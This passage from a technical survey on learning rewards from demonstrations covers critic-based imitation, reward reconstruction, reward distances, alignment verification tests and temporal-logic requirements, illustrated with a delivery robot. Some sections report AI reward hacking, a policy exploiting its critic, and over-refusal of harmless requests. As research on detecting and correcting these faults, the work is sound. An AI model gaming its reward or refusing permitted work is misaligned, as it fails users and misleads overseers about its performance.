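Plain imitation can go wrong in a similar way. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned only on counterexamples to false claims. The model learned what counterexamples look like, but not that they must contradict the claim. Its success rate on true theorems, which have no counterexamples, fell from 27% to zero. Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker fixed this.

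### A critic that compares answers

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, had more success with expert answers alone. In their method, RARO, one language model plays two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it sees the question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy. It reasons about them and then either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. Both roles learn by reinforcement learning, with these rewards on Countdown:

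| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

If the critic picks an answer and is right with probability p, it earns p on average, so it does better to declare a tie whenever p is below 0.55. A policy can therefore earn 0.6 with an answer that differs from the expert's but is equally good.

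Half of the critic's comparisons use stored answers from earlier in training. Without those answers, the policy cycled through exploits that each worked on the critic for a while.

Countdown is the most informative of the study's three tasks, because a puzzle can have several valid solutions and a program can check any of them. GPT-5 wrote the demonstrations, and the researchers discarded the puzzles it couldn't solve. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested each version on 1,024 new puzzles.

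| Training | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 2.0% |
| Reward for the probability the model gives to the expert's answer | 2.2% |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers with explanations added by the model | 12.5% |
| Repeated training to prefer the expert's answers to the model's own | 40.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7% |
| RARO | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with the exact checker | 57.7% |

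RARO scored 3.3 points below training with the checker, or about 1.5 standard errors. It beat fine-tuning only when it had enough tokens to reason. RARO solved 33.1% of puzzles when limited to 256 tokens and 61.3% with 4,096, while fine-tuning stayed at 40.7% throughout.

The method in the second row of the table directly rewards agreement with one particular answer. Cai and colleagues suspect that it failed because the untrained model's probabilities carried too little information. It may also have failed because correct reasoning towards a different solution receives little reward. On DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems with definite answers, the same method was the strongest alternative to RARO for all three model sizes.

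### Where the critic's standard of correctness comes from

The expert answers only partly explain RARO's success. For the mathematical tasks, RARO prompts the critic to decide which of the two answers is correct, not which one looks like the expert's. In a published example, the critic works out that (45 − 23) + (20 / 10) equals 24 and that the other answer doesn't. All the expert answers in Countdown are correct, so a critic that can do arithmetic can recognise many of the policy's failures by checking whether the answer is right. This ability plays the same role as the wet-floor feature in the delivery task.

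An experiment on DeepMath supports this explanation. When the critic had to judge without reasoning first, it output a tie every time, and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached only 35.9%, compared with 35.7% for supervised fine-tuning and 41.3% for the full method. Damani and colleagues' discriminator also gave a score without writing out reasoning, which may be why it learned the style of a repair but not its correctness. The tasks differ too much for this to be a controlled comparison.

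Even with reasoning, the critic is an imperfect checker. In training on DeepMath, it came to declare a tie about 70% of the time, although the finished policy solved only 41.3% of the test problems. If accuracy in training was similar, more than a quarter of the comparisons were ties in which the policy's answer was wrong. With 7 billion parameters, RARO solved 57.5% of the test problems, against 49.3% for the best other method without a checker and 66.2% for training with one. The larger gap between RARO and training with a checker makes sense, because verifying an answer to these problems can be as hard as finding it.

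The third task was writing poems, which have no correctness check. GPT-5 chose the 7-billion-parameter RARO model's poem over the expert's in 25.0% of comparisons, compared with 5.9% for supervised fine-tuning. The RARO model's scores oscillated during training. Cai and colleagues say future work should establish when such swings reflect several equally valid styles and when they are harmful instability.

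RARO trains a model by comparing its answers with the expert's, but the study's tests measure correctness or judged quality, not similarity to the expert's answers. So we don't know how many of the solved Countdown puzzles had solutions that differed from GPT-5's.

### Using the expert's final answer as a check

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) looked at both correctness and format in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a critic to score the tokens of a chain of reasoning. They warn that labelling all expert reasoning as good and all model reasoning as bad teaches the critic to recognise style. They therefore label the model's reasoning as good if it reaches the expert's final answer. They also insert errors into expert reasoning and label the result as bad, so that an expert-like style no longer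 guarantees a good score.

They tested these changes with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. With the simple labels, the learned reward had a correlation of 0.18 with correctness and 0.28 with format. With both changes, the correlation rose to 0.54 for correctness and fell to 0.11 for format. The answer rule alone raised the share of problems the model solved on the first attempt from 31% to 56%.

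In the main experiments, the best of three versions of R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. Picking the best version each time somewhat overstates the method's advantage. In some runs, the learned reward rose without any lasting gain in accuracy, especially when the critic scored every token.

The answer rule comes close to being an external verifier, though Fanconi and colleagues say that R-AIRL needs none. A GSM8K problem has a single correct number, so an answer is correct exactly when it matches a correct expert's. The rule still allows different reasoning to reach that number. On Countdown, where final answers can also differ, a rule that compared expressions as text would label 20 / 10 − (23 − 45) as bad.

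### Reconstructing the reward behind a trained model

Researchers can also use inverse reinforcement learning to find out what an existing model's training rewarded. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) study models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model fitted to people's comparisons scores the answers. Here the trained model is the expert and the reward model is the true reward, whether or not it captures what people wanted.

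Their method compares the trained model πᴱ with the baseline model π₀ from which training started. It assumes that

πᴱ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where β controls how closely training keeps the model to the baseline, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the maximum entropy formula with the baseline's habits built in. Solving for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β log(πᴱ(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

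The reward is therefore high for answers that training made more common. To estimate it, Beigi and colleagues take one answer from the trained model and four from the baseline for each prompt, then train a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer. With β absorbed into the reward's scale, the network assigns answer i probability exp(Rᵢ)/Σ exp(Rⱼ) of being the trained model's. The method determines the rewards for each prompt only up to an added constant, which is harmless here.

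The researchers tested this with five known reward models, so they could compare each reconstruction with the original. The rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They warn that a high correlation isn't enough, because a reconstructed reward may match the original on average but differ in the regions that most influence training. They therefore trained new models from the baseline on the reconstructed rewards, with the same training settings, and compared them with the originals.

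GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers in 45.8 to 49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. Only the lowest win rate, 45.8 ± 2.5%, is clearly below 50%. The new models' true reward was lower by 0.06 to 0.26. The study also compares the method with simpler ways of reproducing the trained model.

| Model | Divergence from the trained model | True reward | Win rate against the trained model |
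|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0458 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the trained model's answers | 0.0442 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Trained on the reconstructed reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Trained model | 0 | 4.55 | 50% |

By these figures, the reconstructed reward recovers about 94% of the gain in true reward, slightly less than the 96 to 99% that Beigi and colleagues state. It still reproduces the trained model's performance well.

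### What near-identical outputs prove about the objective

A win rate near 50% means that a judge finds two models about equally good, which can happen even when their answers are quite different if the task has many acceptable answers. The low divergence is more direct evidence that the outputs are similar, but the baseline's divergence was already only 0.0458, and training on the reconstructed reward roughly halved it.

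Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the trained model's answers to the baseline's, came closer on all three measures without learning a separate reward. A method can therefore produce close outputs without explicitly reconstructing the objective. The formula for R also gives a reward for almost any pair of models, even when the second model learned by plain imitation and never had a reward. As with the reward log π(a|s), a good fit doesn't show that the model's training used that reward.

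Even if training did use a reward and the reconstruction is right about all common answers, it can still be wrong about a rare one. Suppose the baseline produces a harmful answer one time in a million. The true reward is 0 for ordinary answers and −5 for the harmful one, but the reconstruction assigns it +5.

| Strength of the pull to the baseline | Harmful answers under the true reward | Harmful answers under the reconstruction |
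|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | Fewer than 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 6,700 |
| β = 0.25 | Practically none | 99.8% |

At β = 1, comparing 1,000 answers would probably turn up no harmful ones, so the two models would look identical. With a weaker pull to the baseline, the same reward produces a model that almost always gives the harmful answer. Near-identical outputs show only that a reward reproduces one change in behaviour, from one baseline, under one training procedure and on the prompts tested. The reward could still have a different effect under stronger training or on unfamiliar prompts, and intent, in the sense used earlier, concerns such changes.

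Beigi and colleagues accept that several rewards can explain the same model and don't claim to recover the exact original. Two other papers address this ambiguity directly. *Learning from Failures* (2025) focuses on pairs of answers where the reward model is uncertain or wrong, and reports that this shrinks the feasible reward set. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies Bayesian inference to language models and flags unfamiliar prompts where the inferred objective shouldn't be trusted.

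Changing the reconstructed reward and retraining the model is a more demanding test than matching outputs. Beigi and colleagues split their reward into features and looked for those that were unusually active in known cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task well. They then trained with a penalty on the suspect features. In one model, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is evidence that the reconstructed reward captured something that influences the model's behaviour. But the search needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of a fault, so it works only for faults that somebody has already noticed.

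## How is a learned reward checked against the requirements of the task?

The usual evaluation measures can miss a fault in a learned reward because they compare the agent with the expert, the learned reward itself, or a simple record of success. The table applies these measures to the three delivery routes, where the requirement is still to reach the goal without crossing a wet floor.

| Measure | A | B | C |
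|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the expert's steps matched | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Return under the goal-only reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Return under the A-bonus reward | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Parcel delivered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Requirement met | Yes | Yes | No |

B scores as low as C on similarity to the expert. Return under a learned reward can't be used to find a fault in that reward, so C earns the full return under the goal-only reward. B rightly passes a check against the delivery record, but C passes too because the record doesn't include how the parcel got there.

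A success rate can miss errors made along the way. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. Every recording ends in success, yet annotators marked 418 stretches of error, such as empty grasps and dropped objects, all but 18 of them in the bottle task. Wang and colleagues train a model on these recordings to estimate progress, with a target that falls during each marked error. A progress score doesn't depend on resemblance to the demonstrator, so route B could score well. Route C's wet crossing would lower the score only if someone had marked such crossings as errors.

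### What robotics papers measure today

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly thorough set of measures. The method first uses the demonstrations to train a diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. It then uses this policy's information about which nearby actions the expert would be more likely to take to estimate action values, and works back from those values to a reward. The method requires the expert's action to score above slightly altered versions of itself, but not above every other action, because several quite different actions may be equally good.

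In maze and kitchen tasks, the researchers trained a new policy on the learned reward and counted successes or completed subtasks. In two harder manipulation tasks, they measured how well the reward separated high-quality from low-quality trajectories. In all six settings, they also compared the learned reward with the true reward on the same states and actions. The average linear correlation was 0.77 and the average rank correlation was 0.85. The method came first in five of the six settings on each measure of correlation.

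These measures may miss a wet crossing, depending on what the researchers put into them. If all the low-quality trajectories were ones that failed to deliver the parcel, the goal-only reward would classify every trajectory correctly and still allow route C.

Correlation can mislead even when the sample includes C. The true and goal-only rewards differ only in C, and their correlation is 0.82 across the four states that the robot can enter after the start, with each state counted once. This is above the average in the robotics study. Moving the true reward from the goal to the corridors, as in the earlier example of shifted reward, leaves each route's return unchanged but reduces the correlation with the original to zero.

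### Reward distances

A reward distance removes harmless differences between two rewards before comparing them. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced the best-known one, EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC converts each reward to a standard form that potential shaping can't change, then computes the correlation between the two forms, so differences in scale don't matter either. In 2023, Skalse, Farnik and colleagues introduced *STARC*, a family of distances that also ignore changes that only move reward between an action's possible next states. They prove that a STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on how badly optimising one reward can turn out under the other.

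We can apply the STARC method to the returns of the three routes by subtracting their average, rescaling the result to length 1 unless it is zero, and measuring the straight-line distance to the true reward.

| Reward | In A, B, C and at the goal | Correlation with the true reward | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0, 0, −1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| True, paid in the corridors | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
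| Goal-only | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.82 | 1 |
| A-bonus | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.71 | 1 |

The distance does not increase when reward is given early, which is harmless in this building. The two wrong rewards are also equally far from the true one, although only the goal-only reward can send the robot into C while A is open. Because the distance is a single number for the whole reward, it doesn't show which requirement is at risk.

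Measuring these distances requires the true reward. Researchers know it in a simulator, but a building manager learns a reward because the true one is unknown. The manager could still measure the distance between rewards learned in two training runs. A large distance would be a warning that at least one of them is wrong, but a small one could mean that both are wrong in the same way.

### The compatibility test

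Lazzati and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need the true reward. It measures how far the expert falls short of the best possible return under a candidate reward r:

J*(r) − J(πᴱ, r).

A reward passes if this gap is at most some threshold Δ. At Δ = 0, the rewards that pass are exactly the feasible reward set. A looser threshold allows for noisy data and imperfect experts. The size of the gap also measures how wrong a reward is, which membership of the set doesn't. For the expert who always eats the muffin, a reward that puts the cake 0.01 above the muffin has a gap of 0.01, while a reward of −1 for the muffin and the cake and +1 for the bad soup has a gap of 2. The feasible reward set excludes both, but the first is clearly the smaller error.

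The CATY-IRL algorithm explores the environment without using the demonstrations and can then classify any proposed reward. It estimates the best possible return from the exploration data and the expert's return from the demonstrations, then subtracts the second from the first. If the estimated gap is accurate to within ε, setting the acceptance threshold Δ to ε accepts every feasible reward and no reward with a true gap above 2ε. When rewards are weighted sums of features, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of features, not the number of states. The paper proves these results but reports no experiments.

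In the delivery task, the true, goal-only and A-bonus rewards all have a gap of zero and pass the strictest version of the test. The goal-only reward passes because a tie between A and C doesn't affect the gap. A reward with returns of (1, 1, 2) has a gap of 1 and fails. Failing the test is therefore good evidence against a reward, but passing is only weak evidence for it. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has the same limits as the feasible reward set.

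### Training again from scratch

Many methods train the reward and a policy together, and researchers then evaluate that policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) tested whether the finished reward could train a new policy from scratch. In small tabular environments and in continuous control, they found that rewards learned from human preferences could fail this test even when the first policy had done well. This is probably because the reward had been corrected only in the states the first policy visited, and a new policy visits different states early in training.

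*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same test to rewards that its method repaired with human feedback. New policies with different random seeds came close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance got worse when the new policy trained for many more steps than the repair had used, so the repaired reward is reliable only up to a certain amount of optimisation. The paper recommends keeping the number of steps the same.

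Retraining exposes some faults in the delivery task but not others. If ten agents train on the goal-only reward and each settles on a tied route at random, the chance that at least one chooses C is about 98%, so an evaluator who is checking the floor will probably see the fault. Ten agents trained on the A-bonus reward all take A. To expose that fault, the evaluator also has to close corridor A, as in the transfer tests described earlier.

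### A driving test for robots

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for a short test, like a driving test, that tells a person whether a robot shares their objective. The tester doesn't need to recover the robot's whole reward function. They call a policy π ε-value aligned with a person's reward function R if, in every state s,

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε,

where V* is the best attainable value under R and V^π is the value of the robot's policy under R. Alignment is exact when ε is zero.

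Much of the theory assumes a rational robot, which always takes an optimal action under some reward function R′. Such a robot is exactly aligned if every policy that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under the person's reward R. This definition suits tasks with several right solutions, because R′ need not make all of them optimal. In the original building, the A-bonus reward is aligned because its only optimal route is A. The goal-only reward is not aligned, because C is optimal under it but not under R. If somebody closes corridor A, the A-bonus reward stops being aligned too.

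To build the test, Brown and colleagues assume that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same features. Let Φ(s, a) be the expected discounted total of each feature if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows a policy that is optimal for the person. In each state, the tester pairs every action a that is optimal for the person with every action b that isn't, and checks that the robot's weights w′ satisfy

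w′·(Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0.

Some of these inequalities follow from others, and a linear program removes the redundant ones. The tester can then use the same short list for any robot with these features, without working out each robot's optimal policy.

For the delivery task, the list contains two inequalities, which require the robot to value both A and B above C. Any reward that satisfies both inequalities is task-aligned. The goal-only reward fails both. The A-bonus reward fails the second because it values B and C equally, although it meets the definition of alignment while A is open. Brown and colleagues describe their condition as sufficient but not necessary, so the test can reject an aligned robot. Here the rejection is useful because the tie between B and C is the fault that appears when A closes.

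The simplest way for the tester to check the reward is to read its weights directly. If the robot reports only its reward in individual states, k well-chosen states are enough to work out k weights. The tester can also use the robot's state and action values, or ask which of two whole runs it prefers. In one grid example, the reward is +50 for a green goal, −1 for each white cell and −50 for water, and two preference questions are enough. The first tests whether the robot prefers finishing to wandering over white cells, and the second tests whether it prefers white cells to water. Two questions would also be enough for the delivery robot, one comparing routes A and C and the other comparing B and C. The tester has to know the right answer to the second question already, because recordings of route A don't show it.

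The guarantee can fail when the person has several optimal policies, because the inequalities are calculated as if the robot's later choices will follow one particular policy. Suppose the start also leads to a storeroom with a left and a right exit, and the features record which exit the robot uses. The person's reward is 1 for corridor A and 0 for the storeroom, whichever exit the robot takes. The tester's policy happens to use the left exit. A robot whose reward is 1 for A, 0 for the left exit and 5 for the right exit passes the test, because its reward for A is higher than its reward for the storeroom followed by the left exit. The robot then enters the storeroom, leaves by the right exit and earns a true return of 0. Checking the inequalities for every deterministic policy that is optimal for the person would prevent this, but a task can have very many such policies.

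### How well the questions work

When the tester can only ask what the robot would do in a given state, exact verification is impossible, because a robot that acts at random might answer differently next time. Brown and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the states to ask about: states where the best action is much better than the average action, states along the runs that would teach a learner most about the reward, and the states that produced the inequalities. In random grids, testing on the teaching runs was the most accurate of the three and close to perfect. Testing on the inequality states took fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots. Tests based on weights or preferences made no errors.

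People usually can't write down their reward function, so another experiment built the test from answers to preference questions. In a driving simulator, a program with a known reward played the person's role by comparing pairs of trajectories. The best tests classified every candidate reward correctly, and asking more than 50 questions added little. One test that made no errors kept only six of the 100 questions. With answers from real people, a pilot test reached 72% accuracy. One possible reason for the lower accuracy is that the features could express the simulated person's reward exactly, which may not be true for real people.

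Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions can be enough to verify ε-alignment in every environment with the same states and reward function, even if the actions and their effects differ. Checking a reward this way can take far fewer questions than learning it with Amin and Singh's method. But few testers could carry out this check, because each question requires them to build a custom environment and observe the robot's entire optimal policy in it.

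A tolerance on value also doesn't always match a requirement. Suppose B is slightly longer and has a return of 0.95. A robot that always takes B falls 0.05 short of the best return, and so does one that takes A on 95% of runs and C on the other 5%. Any tolerance ε that accepts the first robot also accepts the second, although only the first stays dry on every run. Somebody has to state the requirement separately from the reward to tell them apart.

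### Writing the requirement as a formula

In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021) state requirements in a formal language for describing how measured quantities change over time. The simplest formula is a condition f > 0, where f is a measurement of the current state. Longer formulas combine these conditions using "not", "and" and "or", and operators for time, including G ("always") and F ("eventually").

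Each formula has a yes-or-no answer for a given run and also a robustness score, which measures how comfortably the run meets the requirement or how badly it fails. The usual rules for the score are:

- for a basic condition, the value of f at that time;
- for "not", the same score with its sign reversed;
- for "and", the lower of the two scores, and for "or", the higher;
- for "always", the lowest score at any time in the run;
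- for "eventually", the highest score at any time in the run.

A positive score means that the run meets the requirement, and a negative score means that it doesn't.

Let d_goal and d_wet be the robot's distances in metres from the goal and from the nearest wet floor. "Reach the goal and never touch the wet floor" could then become

F(0.5 − d_goal > 0) and G(d_wet − 0.2 > 0).

The robot has to come within half a metre of the goal at least once and stay more than 20 centimetres from the water throughout. Suppose we measure its distance from the goal and from the water at the start, halfway and at the end.

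| Run | d_goal | d_wet | Score for reaching the goal | Score for staying dry | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through A | 10, 5, 0 | 6, 8, 5 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Through B | 10, 5, 0 | 6, 3, 5 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Through C | 10, 5, 0 | 6, 0, 5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Stays at the start | 10, 10, 10 | 6, 6, 6 | −9.5 | 5.8 | −9.5 |

Of the four runs, only A and B satisfy the formula. The calculation uses neither a demonstration nor a reward. In a real building, the measurements would have to be much more frequent, or the robot could cross a puddle between two of them.

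A formula applies to a whole run, so it can also express requirements that no Markov reward can. In the building with two corridors in a row, where the robot must keep to the same side in both, the formula is "always left, or always right".

The size of the score needs more care than its sign. Route A stays further from the water than B does, so a designer who used the score for staying dry as a reward would teach the robot to prefer A. That preference may be reasonable, but the original requirement didn't include it.

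### Learning from a model checker's counterexamples

When chance is involved, checking a formula against a single run can't show whether a policy is acceptable, since almost any policy might have an unlucky run. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) therefore sets a limit on a probability. For example, the robot must have at most a 20% chance of entering an unsafe area within 64 steps. A program called a probabilistic model checker can calculate this chance from the policy and a model of the environment.

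Their example is an eight-by-eight grid in which the agent moves at random 20% of the time. The expert's policy enters an unsafe cell on 24.6% of runs, but all 10,000 demonstrations avoid these cells, so they can't be a random sample of the expert's behaviour. From these demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm learned that the goal was valuable but not that the unsafe cells were dangerous, so its reward was much like the goal-only reward. The resulting policy entered an unsafe cell on 82.6% of runs.

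Zhou and Li's solution puts the model checker inside the learning loop. When the learner proposes a policy, the checker either confirms that it meets the limit or returns a counterexample, the smallest set of unsafe trajectories whose total probability exceeds the limit. The learner then looks for reward weights w that separate the expert from the safe policies found so far, and those safe policies from the counterexamples. For one safe policy π and one counterexample, it maximises

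w·[k(μᴱ − μ(π)) + (1 − k)(μ(π) − μ(cex))],

where each μ is a list of feature expectations, cex is the counterexample and k sets the balance between imitation and safety. With a limit of 20%, the final policy entered an unsafe cell on 19.0% of runs. With a limit of 5%, the figure was 4.2%. Both policies are safer than the expert, whose own policy would have failed either check.

A counterexample can supply the information about C that the delivery demonstrations lack. Suppose there is one feature per corridor, and the learner has found a safe policy that uses B and an unsafe one that uses C. With k = 1/2, the best weights of length 1 are 0.71 for A, 0 for B and −0.71 for C. This reward ranks the corridors A, B, C, so a robot trained on it goes through B if A closes. The ranking depends on the balance set by k. With k = 2/3, the weights are proportional to (2, −1, −1), which is the A-bonus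 reward again, minus a constant.

The checker's guarantee covers only the policy it checked, in the model it was given. If the learner never proposes C, it never receives a counterexample, and the learned reward may still tie B with C. Anyone who uses the reward in a new building therefore has to run the check again. If no policy both satisfies the limit and matches the expert closely, Zhou and Li put the limit first.

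### Using formulas to rank demonstrations

Puranic and colleagues use formulas earlier, to judge the demonstrations. They divide requirements into hard ones, such as never hitting an obstacle, and soft ones, such as arriving quickly. If a demonstration meets the requirements, the method spreads a positive reward along its path, increasing it towards the goal. If a demonstration breaks a hard requirement, the method penalizes only the states where the violation occurs. It then adds up these rewards, giving more weight to better demonstrations. During training, the robot also receives a score for how well its run so far meets the hard requirements, and the run ends as soon as it violates one.

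This needed far fewer demonstrations than a maximum causal entropy method.

| Environment | Demonstrations for maximum causal entropy | Demonstrations with formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 5-by-5 grid | 70 | 3 |
| 7-by-7 grid | 150 | 5 |
| Frozen lake, 8-by-8 | 800 | 5 |

The comparison isn't quite equal, because the formulas already contain the goal and the obstacles, which the other method has to infer. Still, it shows how many demonstrations a few written requirements can replace. The learned reward still favours demonstrated paths and gives zero to places that no demonstration visited. If the only demonstration goes through A, B and C get the same reward, and the hard requirement keeps the robot out of C during training. Puranic and colleagues tested the finished policies by running them but did not formally verify them.

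A later version lets the robot improve on the demonstrations. In *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2023), the method keeps a collection of the best runs so far, starting with the demonstrations, and learns the reward from that collection. As the robot finds better runs, they replace the old ones and the method updates the reward. It ranks a run by

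(sum of its robustness scores) − λ × (sum of the differences between each pair of scores).

The second term favours runs with balanced scores. The scores (3, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1) both add up to 4, but the differences between scores add up to 6 for the first run and 2 for the second. With λ = 0.5, the totals are 1 and 3. But a sum can let a wide margin on one requirement make up for breaking another. With λ = 0.2, scores of (3, −1) give 1.2 and scores of (0.5, 0.5) give 1, so the run that breaks a requirement ranks higher. Taking the lowest score, as the rule for "and" does, would avoid this.

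Each experiment used five demonstrations of a simulated robot arm, which had to place a cube at a target in one task and open a door in another. Four of the five cube demonstrations succeeded, and the final policy succeeded in 96 of 100 tests. Three of the five door demonstrations succeeded, and the final policy succeeded in all 100 tests. In the cube task, the robot lifted the cube when the target was in the air but pushed it along the table when the target was on the surface. Puranic and colleagues suggest that this may be an acceptable behaviour that nobody had demonstrated.

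This is one of the clearest examples of an agent finding its own right solution, because the requirement was written down in advance and the solution met it. But the formula covered only the cube's final position and the time taken. If the cube were fragile or the table easily scratched, pushing would be equivalent to corridor C but would still satisfy the formula.

### Inferring the requirement itself

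Writing a complete formula can be difficult, so some researchers infer it from demonstrations. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, describe a robot that is already required to reach a charging tile and avoid lava. Its operator also wants it to dry off before charging if it has stepped in water, and shows this in five demonstrations. The method picked the intended formula from 930 candidates in about 95 seconds.

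They use the same grid to argue for inferring a formula rather than a reward, because a formula that forbids lava forbids it wherever the chargers are. A maximum entropy reward for reaching a charger and avoiding lava worked in the original layout, but when they removed one charging tile, the route with the highest discounted return went through the lava.

To choose a formula, the method compares the share p of demonstrations that satisfy it with the share q of random runs that do. Among formulas with p at least as large as q, it picks the one with the highest

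p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

A formula scores well if demonstrators satisfy it far more often than expected by chance. Suppose a random run in the delivery task is equally likely to use any corridor.

| Candidate requirement | Share of random runs that meet it | Score after ten runs through A | Score after seven runs through A and three through B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
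| Stay off the wet floor | 2/3 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Use corridor A | 1/3 | 1.10 | 0.28 |

If the expert always takes corridor A, the method concludes that the robot must use it. Inferring a formula therefore doesn't prevent the method from mistaking the expert's habit for a requirement. It may make the consequences worse, because a robot that treats corridor A as a strict requirement has no acceptable option when A closes. The method picks the right requirement when three runs go through B, but if only one in ten did, it would still pick corridor A and treat the run through B as a mistake.

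*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that builds formulas from three kinds of condition: things that must always hold, subtasks the robot must complete, and the order of those subtasks. The method assigns probabilities to many candidate formulas instead of choosing one. The inferred formulas were more than 90% similar to the true ones in an artificial task and in setting a dinner table. Shah and colleagues point out that a robot that can recognise an acceptable run is free to try runs nobody has shown it.

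Their method also favours formulas with more conditions. Each extra condition that a demonstration satisfies doubles that demonstration's likelihood, so after ten runs through A, adding "use corridor A" makes a formula 1,024 times as likely, before taking the prior into account. The designer can prevent this by leaving the condition off the list of candidates, which is the same kind of decision as leaving out the corridor features. The method can also learn from runs that a person has labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and one acceptable run through B would count heavily against the extra condition.

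### Why written requirements don't replace demonstrations

A designer can reward the robot for satisfying a formula that states the requirements, without using demonstrations, if the formula is complete and the robot can find a solution by trial and error, as in the delivery task. In most of the experiments above, though, the formula covers only part of what the designer wants or the robot needs.

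The door formula required the arm to reach the handle and rotate the door's hinge by at least 0.3 radians. It didn't specify how to turn the handle or when to pull, and the robot would have had trouble discovering this from the formula alone. Demonstrations showed it where to start. Demonstrations can also convey style, such as the small edits in Damani and colleagues' program repairs, which is often easier to show than to define.

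A partial requirement can also make a flawed reward much less dangerous. Suppose the delivery robot first discards any route that crosses a wet floor, then picks the remaining route with the highest learned reward. When A is open, the robot takes A under the A-bonus reward and either A or B under the goal-only reward. When A is closed, it takes B under both. Neither reward is task-aligned, but the robot behaves acceptably under both because the requirement rules out C and the robot uses the learned reward only to choose among acceptable routes.

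This division of labour works only for failures that someone has thought to rule out. The building manager has to realise that wet floors matter and give the robot a way to detect them. If a glass door in corridor B is easy to break and nobody mentions it, the formula will accept a run that breaks the door, and demonstrations through A won't reveal the mistake.
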